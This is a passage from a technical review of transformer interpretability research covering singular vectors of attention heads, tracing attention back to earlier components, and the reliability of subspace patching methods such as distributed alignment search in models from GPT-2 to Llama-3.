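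In these runs, Franco and colleagues gave every pair a different target score. With 20 pairs, the targets ran from 26 down to 7, so each pair got its own singular value. If two pairs had equal strength, their singular values would also be equal, and the singular vectors would no longer be unique. A real head could therefore use two perfectly separate features without either appearing as a singular vector.

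### Uneven features, rotary positions and crowded heads

For singular vectors to match features exactly, the features must spread evenly in all directions. A third theorem allows slight unevenness. When the query and key features are equally uneven, its guarantee is informative only if every direction's share of the features is within about 11% of an even share.

Real features are spread far more unevenly than the theorem allows. Franco and colleagues estimated the unevenness in GPT-2 small using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, in this case 24,576 per layer. Depending on the layer, the most crowded direction in the residual stream held 11 to 56 times the share it would have if features were spread evenly.

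They therefore went back to the artificial model, froze its features, stretched them along one random direction by up to a similar amount, and trained only the head. Even near the maximum stretch, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, which they describe as good alignment. But a random vector would score about 0.61, because they took each feature's best match among ten perpendicular directions in a ten-dimensional space. Multiplying the singular vectors by $\Sigma_X$ brought them much closer to the features, as the first theorem predicts. Applying this correction to a language model requires a list of the model's features, which the method is supposed to supply.

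Rotary position encoding raises a different difficulty. It rotates pairs of coordinates in the query and key at different speeds, so the QK matrix depends on the distance between tokens. Franco and colleagues trained a head with five such pairs of coordinates on a context of 16 tokens. Three of its feature pairs mattered equally at all distances, while the target score for a fourth rose and fell with distance. All four still aligned with singular vectors of the QK matrix for distance zero. The head encoded the first three in slowly rotating coordinates, which barely turn over 16 tokens, and the fourth in coordinates whose rotation speed matched the rise and fall of its target score.

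That was a favourable case, because the experimenters had chosen a target that oscillated at exactly one of the available speeds. A head that attends one token back needs a sharp peak at a single distance, which takes several speeds to build. But Pythia-160M uses rotary encoding and its terms are still sparse, so the encoding doesn't prevent sparsity in a real model.

The last complication arises when a head has more feature pairs to detect than dimensions. Franco and colleagues tested a head of width 5 with between five and ten pairs. The pairs with the highest targets each kept their own singular vector, while the weakest pairs all shared the vector with the smallest singular value. A head of width 10 with up to 20 pairs showed the same pattern. Such a head can't distinguish the features that share a vector, and it may even respond to a query feature from one pair and a key feature from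 another.

If real heads are crowded like this, the finding that large terms often belong to small singular values becomes harder to interpret. In the artificial model, features get mixed together at the smallest singular value. A single large term in a real head would then still correspond to one dimension, but that dimension might combine several features.

### From a head's attention to its writers

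Once the important singular pairs are known for a given input, finding the components that supplied the signal is mostly addition, because the stream is a sum of their outputs. In their 2024 method, Franco and Crovella estimated how much an earlier head contributes through the destination token as

$$\sum_{k\in K} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\,(u_k\cdot\Delta_w),$$

where *K* is the set of important pairs and $\Delta_w$ is what the earlier head wrote at that position. The square root divides each gain evenly between the query and key sides. They kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied 70% of the total, and then repeated the procedure from each of those heads.

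A trace over 256 IOI prompts started from the three name movers of GPT-2 small. Its most frequent connections joined 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 known circuit heads that it could have reached. A trace that used all 64 pairs of singular vectors missed most of the known heads, so discarding the small terms removes noise. The first trace also found heads outside the known circuit. Head 2.8, for example, attends to the verb and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6.

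To test the connections, they removed the part of a writer's output that lay in the chosen directions. This typically changed the length of the stream vector by less than 1%. Nearly all of the removals lowered the model's preference for the correct name, and doubling the same part raised it. As a control, they made the same changes in an equal number of the head's other singular directions. For some connections into name mover 9.6, removing the signal at the head's input lowered its attention score but improved the model's answer. A signal can therefore cause a head's attention without helping the model's prediction.

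In 2025, Franco and Crovella turned this procedure into a defined problem. When a head attends to a particular token, they look for the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that the head would not have attended there if those components hadn't written into that subspace. They first choose the subspace spanned by the smallest set of singular vectors whose terms add up to the relative attention. Without the restriction to singular vectors, one dimension would always be enough. They then divide the relative attention among the earlier components and take the smallest set whose contributions reach the total.

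If the chosen contributions add up to at least the whole relative attention, removing them reduces it to zero or less, so the token can't receive more than an even share of the attention. The method needs one forward pass per prompt, with no patching and no second prompt for comparison.

The method removes more than it needs to, because a head can stop favouring a token well before its attention to that token falls to an even share. Franco and Crovella's successor method, ACC++, works with the attention weight itself and finds smaller signals (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026, *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*).

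### Signals that many heads read

The 2025 method also found signals that don't belong to any particular pair of heads. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head with no useful information to move still has to attend somewhere. It usually attends to the first token, which interpretability researchers call an attention sink. Franco and Crovella traced this behaviour to what they call control signals, low-dimensional signals that affect many heads at once. The ones they show are at the source token in GPT-2 and at the destination token in Google's Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues later described control signals as singular vectors that are nearly identical across several heads.

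If many heads have almost the same key direction, one large component along it in the first token's vector raises that token's score in all of them. To redirect one head's attention, a signal then has to outweigh this attention sink. The 2024 counts left out every case in which a head attended to the first token, so they cover only cases in which something had outweighed the sink.

Control signals occupy small subspaces and many components use them, but they aren't messages from one head to another. These shared directions might explain part of Wang's finding that many pairs of heads in GPT-2 small have composition scores above chance. Removing them from the weights and recomputing the scores would show how much they explain.

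## How much of a behaviour a small subspace carries

Tracing a head's attention back to a few singular vectors shows which directions its score depended on, but not how much of the model's behaviour depends on them. To measure that, researchers overwrite or delete a small part of the residual stream and run the rest of the model. Four studies have done this, or something close to it, in models from GPT-2 small to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

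### Patching and deletion

Let the columns of *V* be *k* perpendicular unit vectors. The matrix $P = VV^T$ then projects any vector onto the subspace they span. Subspace patching changes a stream vector *x* to

$$x' = x + P\,(x_{\text{source}} - x),$$

where $x_{\text{source}}$ is the vector at the corresponding place in a run on another input. Deletion changes it to

$$x' = x - Px.$$

In the earlier example, $x = (2, 5, 5)$ and $v = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, and their dot product is 7. If the source vector is $(9, 5, -10)$, its dot product with $v$ is −5, so patching subtracts $12v$ from $x$ and gives $(2, -2.2, -4.6)$. The first coordinate stays at 2, although the source has 9 there, because that coordinate lies outside the subspace. Deletion subtracts $7v$ from $x$ and gives $(2, 0.8, -0.6)$.

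As with whole activations, patching a subspace from a working prompt into a failing one tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, although the failing run still supplies everything outside the subspace. Deleting the subspace tests whether it is necessary, but this has the same drawback as zero ablation, so a drop in performance means little without a comparison. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), the distance between brackets could be decoded from a few dimensions, but the model didn't need it in that form. Deleting those dimensions had almost no effect, while deleting the same number of random dimensions substantially harmed performance.

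Neither operation identifies which components write to the subspace or read from it. The subspace holds the sum of what all earlier components wrote there, and the altered vector goes to every later component at that position and every later head that attends to that position. If patching two dimensions restores a behaviour, one head or many could be reading them. To test a channel between two components, a researcher has to confine the change to one route, as path patching does.

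### Choosing the subspace

The simplest way to choose a subspace is to run principal component analysis (PCA) on recorded activations and keep the top few directions. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui used PCA in 2024 to find a subspace that encodes the order in which entities appear, and redirected a model's answers by editing it, according to Prakash and colleagues' project page for the second of the four studies. PCA doesn't use the output, so it can select directions along which activations vary a lot but which have no effect on the output. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the stream would raise an output score fastest, but real inputs may not differ in that direction.

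Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the subspace from interventions. The researcher first proposes a variable that the model might compute, such as whether two objects are equal, and works out how the output should change if that variable took its value from another input. Gradient descent then finds a rotation of the axes such that replacing the first *k* rotated coordinates with those from the other input produces that change. The researcher chooses *k* in advance, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns it. The original paper, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), found perfect alignments in small experiments on equality and on lexical entailment. But the entailment representation turned out to split into representations of the individual words, which shows that a subspace can pass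 the test for one variable while carrying more detailed information.

Another method starts from the singular vectors of a set of recorded activations and learns a mask that selects which of them to swap. A penalty on the size of the mask keeps the number of selected vectors low.

Methods that learn from the output can find subspaces with a larger effect than the whole vector. Suppose the output is the sum of two coordinates, and the source differs from the base by (3, −1). Patching both coordinates raises the output by 2, but patching only the first raises it by 3, or 150% of the full effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

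With film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, they found that one direction out of 896, learned by DAS with its usual training loss, moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they trained DAS to match the full effect instead of rewarding ever larger ones, most of the excess disappeared in the models they tested. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) therefore treats the full patch as a reference, not an upper limit. Accuracy can hide the problem, because pushing the output further doesn't change an answer that is already correct. A patch may also work through a direction that the undisturbed model doesn't use. According to *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), the usual checks of sufficiency and necessity don't detect this illusion.

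### Three dimensions for four answers

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla 70B answers multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. It answers 68% correctly, while the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions perform at about chance. In the 70B model, they found a group of heads that attend from the last token to the label of the correct answer and copy that letter to the output.

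One study ran 1,024 prompts and collected each head's queries at the last token and its keys at the four answer labels. It subtracted the average query and the average key, applied the SVD to what was left, and kept three dimensions out of 128. It then took queries and keys from a prompt with a different correct answer, reduced them to those three dimensions, and patched the resulting attention into the original run. This had the same effect on the loss as using the full queries and keys.

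The three dimensions held only about 65% to 80% of the variance, yet removing the rest caused no measurable harm on this task. But the number three depends largely on the task. Four points span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted, and the keys for A, B, C and D formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. Any head that only had to tell four labels apart could do it in three dimensions. A test with ten options would show whether these heads use more dimensions.

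Removing the prompt's introductory sentence or replacing its line breaks with other separators made little difference, but when Lieberum and colleagues replaced the labels A to D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but were shorter. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly even without any intervention, and the heads did not seem to contribute. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the subspace encodes an item's place in a list together with something specific to the letters.

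The values generalised less well. Three dimensions were also enough for them on the original labels, but not on new ones. This makes sense, because a head that copies a letter must carry that letter's identity, and a subspace built from four letters need not represent any others.

This is the only study of the four that measures dimensions inside a known reader, but it provides less evidence about the writers. Lieberum and colleagues traced a crucial part of the query to head 24.18, which attends to the text of the correct answer. However, the three dimensions describe the whole query, and many components contribute to it.

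### Order information in Llama-3-70B

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories and asked what one of the characters believes a container holds. In one example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. By their account, the model tags each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind, uses the tags to work out which drink is the answer, and only then retrieves the drink's name.

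Their main experiment tests whether the patch carries the drink's name or a tag for its position. In the original story, the answer is "coffee", the second drink. The source story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, so its answer is "tea", the first drink. If the patch carries the name, the model should answer "tea". If it carries the tag, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is the right answer to neither prompt.

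Patching the last token anywhere between layers 34 and 52 gave "beer", and patching it after layer 56 gave "tea". The "beer" result is better evidence than a restored answer would be, because a patch that only delivered the source's answer could not produce it.

To narrow down where the information is, Prakash and colleagues recorded activations from 500 examples and computed their singular vectors. They trained a mask on 80 pairs of stories to select which vectors to swap, then checked it on another 80. Swapping only the selected subspace worked as consistently as swapping the whole vector. They describe the subspaces as low-rank, but the method guarantees only that each uses at most 500 of the stream's 8,192 dimensions. The information could need far fewer, since a choice between first and second takes one number, like the position signal from the inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. The training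 objective also rewards higher scores for the expected answer without limit, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this kind of objective inflates effects.

To find the heads that read the subspace, Prakash and colleagues compared it with every head's query weights. Heads in later layers aligned with it most strongly, which is consistent with where the model fetches the name. Like a composition score, this alignment shows which heads could read the tag, but Prakash and colleagues did not block the subspace for those heads alone to test whether they do.

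The results on other data are evidence against the model reusing a fixed channel. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, patching the whole vector suggested the same sequence of steps at nearly the same layers. But the subspaces were significantly different, even where they seemed to encode the same kind of tag, so a subspace found on one set of stories can't be assumed to work on another. This doesn't prove that the model uses separate channels, because two learned masks could differ simply because several subspaces work equally well. Patching the whole vector also gave matching results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where the subspace experiments would have required too much compute.

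### About 70 dimensions in Llama-3-8B

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model infers a task from examples. Each prompt gives Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new case to complete. In the corrupted version of the prompt, the answers no longer follow a consistent rule. The experiments cover 34 relations, with 90 test cases each.

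They built the subspace at the last token in layer 30 of the 32-layer model. For each prompt, they paired the stream vector with the unembedding vector of the correct answer's first token, which the model uses to compute that token's logit. They then applied the SVD to the covariance between the two sets of vectors and kept enough directions to account for 98% of the squared singular values, which was 73 directions in the 4,096-dimensional stream.

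| What they patched from the clean run | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| The whole vector | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |

Accuracy on the clean prompts was 66.0%. In a second test, Tang and colleagues injected the subspace's contents from a run on a different relation, and the model's answer followed the injected relation in 58.8% of cases. The rate was 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size, 3.3% with one built from unrelated relations, and 2.5% with no injection, so the effect depends on which 73 dimensions they chose. The result was similar in Qwen2.5-7B, where 45 of 3,584 dimensions restored 83.7% of the gap.

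It's less clear that these dimensions carry the task. They come from the unembedding vectors of the answers, two layers before the end, where the model may already have computed the answer. Patching them could just insert the right answer into the corrupted run. The controls don't rule this out, because a random subspace would also miss the answer, as would one built from relations with different answers. The "beer" experiment suggests a test. Patching the subspace's contents from a prompt about France's capital into one about Japan's language should give "Tokyo" if the subspace carries the relation, and "Paris" if it carries the answer.

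The zero for the remaining dimensions may also understate their effect, because accuracy doesn't change when the logits shift but the top token stays the same. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues took the difference between the activations with and without examples and added one part of it at a time to a run without examples. The part outside the subspace gave 39% accuracy when it came from a prompt with one example, and 58% with the most examples. The part inside gave 51% and about 66%, and the full model gave 55% and 75%. Tang and colleagues therefore claim that the subspace is dominant, but not that it is the only carrier.

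The estimate of 73 dimensions was fairly stable. It stayed between 68 and 74 as the number of examples in the prompt varied, and settled at about 61 when more data was used to estimate the subspace. These checks all used the same kind of relations, so they don't show whether a wider range of tasks would need more dimensions. The estimate also depends on the 98% threshold, which is based on covariance rather than the effect on the output.

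### Deleting two dimensions

The smallest subspace is Wang's. Besides mapping the connections between components in seven models, Wang used the weights to look for directions that the whole network shares. Each head's query, key, value and output matrices, along with the embedding and unembedding, gets an equal vote. If *X* is any of these matrices, arranged so that its columns lie in the stream, the votes add up to

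$$S = \sum_X \frac{XX^T}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}.$$

The leading eigenvectors of *S* are the directions that the components, taken together, read and write most strongly. Wang chose the two of the top ten that align most with the position embeddings relative to the token embeddings, reasoning that induction depends on position. The Pythia models have no position embeddings, so Wang estimated their position directions from activations on random tokens. The choice is therefore based on the weights alone only in the GPT-2 models.

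Wang then deleted the two directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the unembedding. Wang again measured copying by how much better the model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears. The table gives the percentage of this improvement that each deletion removed, rounded to the nearest whole number, followed by the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

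| Model | Wang's two directions | Top two from activation PCA | Two largest coordinates | Two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% / +1.6 | 87% / +7.0 | 58% / +4.2 | 0% / +0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 83% / +3.4 | 89% / +7.7 | 71% / +5.1 | 1% / +0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 82% / +1.3 | 87% / +3.4 | −19% / +1.8 | 0% / +0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 96% / +8.1 | 42% / +3.8 | 35% / +2.4 | 3% / +0.2 |
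| Pythia-2.8B | 86% / +9.7 | 78% / +7.2 | 84% / +6.9 | 0% / +0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90% / +8.6 | 85% / +8.2 | 37% / +8.4 | 0% / +0.0 |

Removing two dimensions eliminates 82% to 96% of copying, but it also damages the model's other predictions, as the second figure in each cell shows. A 1.3-nat rise in loss means that the typical probability of the correct next word falls to about a quarter of what it was. A rise of 9.7 nats divides it by about 16,000. Guessing uniformly among some 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so Pythia-2.8B without these two dimensions almost certainly predicts text worse than a uniform guess. It has lost most of its other abilities along with copying.

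In GPT-2 small, Wang's ablation of the 30-head community was more selective than deleting the two dimensions. It removed slightly more of the copying gain but raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.51 nats, less than a third of the increase from the deletion.

Activation PCA, which is not based on communication between components, removed more copying than Wang's directions in GPT-2 medium and large. It also did far more general damage in those models, so Wang's directions are more specific there. In Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, activation PCA removed nearly as much copying as Wang's directions and did slightly less damage to ordinary text.

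Wang's best argument for specificity comes from the separate losses on the two blocks. In GPT-2 small, the deletion raised the loss on the first block only slightly, from 12.56 to 12.84 nats, but raised the loss on the repeat from 0.25 to 11.89, so the model had stopped benefiting from the repetition. However, the first block consists of unpredictable random tokens, so a steady loss there doesn't show that the model's knowledge of language is intact. In the Pythia models, the first-block loss also rose, by 2.8 to 4.0 nats.

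Copying in GPT-2 large depends more on Wang's directions than on other directions of similar importance, so general damage doesn't fully explain the effect of deleting them. Deleting the two coordinates with the largest activations raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.8 nats, more than deleting Wang's directions did, yet the model still copied almost perfectly. A comparison with random directions can't show this, because hardly any component relies on a random pair. The other pairs among the top ten shared directions would be a closer match. Wang tried one such pair in Pythia-160M, the two with the highest eigenvalues, and deleting it removed 46% of the copying gain.

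Part of the damage may come from deletion itself. Wang avoided zero ablation for the heads, but deleting directions from the stream likewise removes any constant that later components rely on. Using

$$x' = x - P\,(x - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average stream vector at that layer, would remove the information and keep the constant. If the loss on ordinary text then stayed low while copying still failed, the case for a specific subspace would be much stronger.

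Even if deleting the two dimensions impaired copying and nothing else, it would show only that copying needs them. They might carry the positional information that a previous-token head needs to attend one step back. Deleting them would then stop the induction circuit, however many dimensions it needs to pass on the previous token's identity.

### What "small" has meant

| Study | Model | Dimensions | What the count describes |
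|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla 70B | 3 of 128 | What a head needs in its queries and keys to tell four labels apart |
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | At most 500 of 8,192 | What a patch needs to redirect the model to the other drink |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 73 of 4,096 | Directions linked to the answers for 34 relations |
| Wang | Six models, 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters | 2 of 768 to 4,096 | Directions whose loss stops copying |

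Tang and colleagues point out that 73 dimensions are only 1.8% of the stream. This comparison makes the subspace look small, but the architecture already limits each head in Llama-3-8B to 128 dimensions, or 3.1% of the stream. The subspace is more than half as wide as a head. If a single pair of heads used all 73 dimensions, that would be poor evidence that pairs use far fewer dimensions than their width allows. Many components probably contribute to the subspace, so each could be using a small part of it, but the patching doesn't show this.

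By the same measure, the three dimensions in Chinchilla are small, at 2.3% of the head's width. The studies differ in model, method and threshold, so their counts can't be placed on a common scale. But they fit the expectation that a channel's size depends on what it carries. The count is three for a choice among four labels and about 70 where the answers come from dozens of relations.

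## When subspace patching misleads

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching one direction can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't keep the relevant information there. The patched direction can combine a part that tracks the concept but that no later component reads with a part that affects the output but is normally inactive. The patch then uses differences in the first part to activate the second, and the model gives the expected answer by a route it doesn't normally use. A successful one-dimensional patch could therefore suggest a narrow channel where none exists.

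### The effect in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1, depending on which of two names came first in the prompt. Later components read only the second coordinate, which is 0 on every normal prompt. The base prompt gives (−1, 0) and the source prompt gives (1, 0). Replacing the whole base activation with the source activation leaves the second coordinate at 0, so the output stays the same.

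Now we patch only along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The dot products with *v* are $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for the base and $1/\sqrt{2}$ for the source, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v$, or (1, 1), and the result is (0, 1). The coordinate that later components read changes from 0 to 1, which changes the output. Neither prompt produces (0, 1) without the patch, but an experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that *v* carries the order of the names.

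More generally, let *u* be an unread direction along which the two activations differ by $\Delta$. Let *w* be a perpendicular direction that later components do read, but along which the activations are equal. Patching along $u\cos\alpha + w\sin\alpha$ moves the activation along *w* by

$$\Delta \cos\alpha \,\sin\alpha,$$

which is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals half of $\Delta$. A method that searches for the strongest effect will therefore favour an even mix of the two.

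### Name order in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect on IOI prompts that differed only in which name came first. They used DAS, which trains a direction for its effect on the output, at two places in the token position where the model makes its prediction. One was the residual stream after layer 8, where the inhibition heads have written their signal. The other was the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which is not part of the known circuit. That MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activity do not reach the residual stream.

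The experiments measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the other name. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it tends to prefer the other name. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model predicts the other name.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
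|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that reaches the stream | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient direction in the stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Patching along the MLP direction removes almost half of the correct name's advantage, although replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increases it. Most of the effect disappears when the unread part of the direction is removed. The patch also makes the MLP write a strong name-order signal into the residual stream, which it hardly does on normal prompts.

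The stream direction passes the same checks. Every direction of the stream is read by some later component, so here "the part that the name movers read" means the 192 dimensions that the three name movers use for their queries. The gradient direction, which most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the two names, has a cosine of 0.78 with the DAS direction, although the two came from different methods. The inhibition heads were the only heads whose output along the DAS direction depended on the order of the names. The one reason for caution is that the DAS direction has a larger effect than the whole stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS's usual training loss produces this kind of excess.

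Larger subspaces can mislead in the same way. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP scored 62% and 13%. Makelov and colleagues then split each direction into read and unread parts and patched all 200 resulting dimensions. This sets each part to a value from the source prompt, so differences in the unread part can no longer change the read part. The scores fell to 17% and 2%.

### Changing facts in GPT-2 XL

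The effect was stronger when they tried to change facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They trained a separate MLP direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along these directions very often changed the answer, but patching the whole MLP activation, or only the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix reads, had almost no effect.

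This may explain why editing a model's weights can change a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. Hase and colleagues had found this with ROME, which adds a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues showed that a one-dimensional intervention on the neurons closely matches ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. Without its unread part, the intervention raised the new answer's probability by less than a thousandth of the possible increase. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a route that was inactive, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

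### Why the effect should be common

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs between two communicating components, even MLPs that play no part in the task. An MLP's output matrix has full rank, so some pattern of neuron activity will write any direction to the stream, including the one that the two components use. The neurons also receive the signal from the stream. Because there are four times as many neurons as stream dimensions, much of the signal remains in activity that the output matrix maps to zero. In every layer of GPT-2 small except the first, the geometry of the neurons' inputs predicted the geometry of this activity with an $R^2$ of about 0.8 or more.

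Subspace patching can mislead regardless of what the MLP has learned. In one experiment, researchers trained a DAS direction in an MLP with random weights, then took the change in output from patching that direction and added it to the trained MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the direction found in the trained MLP.

Another explanation is that the MLP contains two real signals about name order that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. The −8% result can't rule this out. Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely because similar cancellation would have to occur in many MLPs, and because random weights produce the same effect.

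Their experiments suggest two checks for any patched direction. One is to remove the part that nothing downstream reads, and the other is to compare the result with a patch of the whole component. They also recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers pass on at a given position goes through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP.

### Which objections stand

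In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agreed that the effect will be common in MLPs but rejected the word "illusion". In their view, these directions are facts about how networks represent information, and methods such as DAS should find them.

Wu and colleagues base their main technical argument on a small network from the original paper. It takes a number *x*, computes the hidden vector (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, and patching it from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues kept only the part of that direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rose only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full effect, so the check would reject a correct direction.

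This calculation is wrong because subspace patching requires a unit vector, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. If the vector is scaled to length one, the patch turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that scaling would make the loss even larger, but it removes the loss. In general, if two activations differ along a single direction, patching along only the part of that direction that is read, scaled to unit length, has the full effect, however much of the direction is unread.

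The network shows that the checks can miss a problem. Patching along the suspect direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5. Because the output reads only one direction, the suspect direction has a read part that points the same way as the third unit's, so it passes too. Comparing it with a patch of the whole hidden vector doesn't help either, since that vector does carry the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes makes the suspect direction look like the correct one. Their argument about real models therefore depends on treating MLPs and heads as meaningful units.

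Wu and colleagues also argue that an interchange accuracy of 4% means that DAS found nothing in the MLP. They point out that if the probability of the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would shrink by 50% without changing the model's answer. This criticism of the measure is fair, but the logit difference in the experiment started at about 3.3, so a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds in favour of the correct name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

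The paper's own replication also weakens the argument. Interchange accuracy was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, but 0% for every individual head in layer 8, including 8.6 and 8.10, which are known to write the signal. Even together, those two heads stayed below 20%. The paper concludes that the heads share the information, so we should expect low interchange accuracy from a component that supplies only part of the signal.

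Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Many of the directions in that experiment reliably change the answer, but each was trained on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, and it would probably fail on other facts. The IOI directions generalised to new names and sentence templates, but the misleading one, in the MLP, rarely changed the answer. The original paper therefore has no misleading direction that both generalises and reliably changes the answer.

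Part of the disagreement is about what a patch is supposed to show. The route a patch's effect takes through the model doesn't matter for the claim that a direction can control the model, but it is central to the claim that two components normally communicate through that direction. The two sides were fairly close, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), the conference version of the original paper.

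### Directions read off the weights

DAS can find misleading directions because it searches for directions that affect the output. Merullo and colleagues instead took their inhibition directions from the heads' weights. To address this objection, they patched these subspaces between minimally different IOI prompts. The patch reduced the logit difference by 97.5%, compared with 111.5% for the gradient direction, and had an interchange accuracy of 35%, compared with 45.1%.

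The baseline scores they cite, −8% and 0%, are for replacing the whole MLP activation. The misleading MLP direction scored 46.7% and 4.2%, so it is a harder baseline to beat, but the inhibition subspaces still do much better.

A high score alone can't rule out an inactive route, but the way these directions were chosen makes one less likely. If the patch changes only what a rank-one component writes, it replaces one multiple of a fixed vector with another, and the part that later heads read changes in the same proportion as on normal prompts. Because the patch replaces the component's entire output, it can't turn differences that later heads don't read into new activity. This no longer holds if the patch changes the whole stream along the same direction, since other components may write there too.

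Cancellation is still possible, because the head's other 63 components could normally offset the one that the patch changes. Patching the complete outputs of the four inhibition heads would test this. If the effect stayed about the same, cancellation would not be a serious concern.

The result also covers only the position signal. For that signal, patching the subspaces produces about 79% of the 123.6% reduction from patching the whole stream, although the two figures come from different sets of prompts.

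### Patches that leave the usual distribution

In the two-dimensional example, the model never produces the vector (0, 1) on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that interventions generally produce such vectors. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The researchers measured similar departures in real models for DAS, for patches that add the average difference between two classes, and for sparse autoencoder reconstructions.

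Moving activations outside their usual distribution is harmless if later computation ignores the directions that changed, but it is a problem if the change activates something that normal inputs don't. In one of their examples, a unit computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ and outputs zero if the result is negative. The normal activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B, so the unit never activates. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, and this alone changes the network's decision to class A. The same patch also changes the decision for the other class B vector, but through a unit that class A normally uses. A single patch can therefore work through the normal mechanism on one input and through a normally inactive unit on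 another.

Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to normal ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced departures from normal activations without lowering accuracy. They stress that the penalty lowers the risk of hidden routes but doesn't eliminate it, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

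The obvious approach is to flag patched activations that are unusually far from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, does this with Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance by the normal spread in each direction. The library labels a distant activation harmful if the patch also has a large enough effect.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance identifies the harmful cases. They built hidden pathways into four models (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B) and set the pathways so that none became active on the benchmark prompts. They could then switch the pathways off to check whether a successful patch had depended on them.

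Distance from normal activations was a poor way to distinguish patches that succeeded through a hidden pathway from genuine successes. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", the hidden-pathway patches tended to be closer to the nearest normal activation, likely because the added pathway lets a small change alter the choice. Mahalanobis distance did better in some cases and worse than guessing in others.

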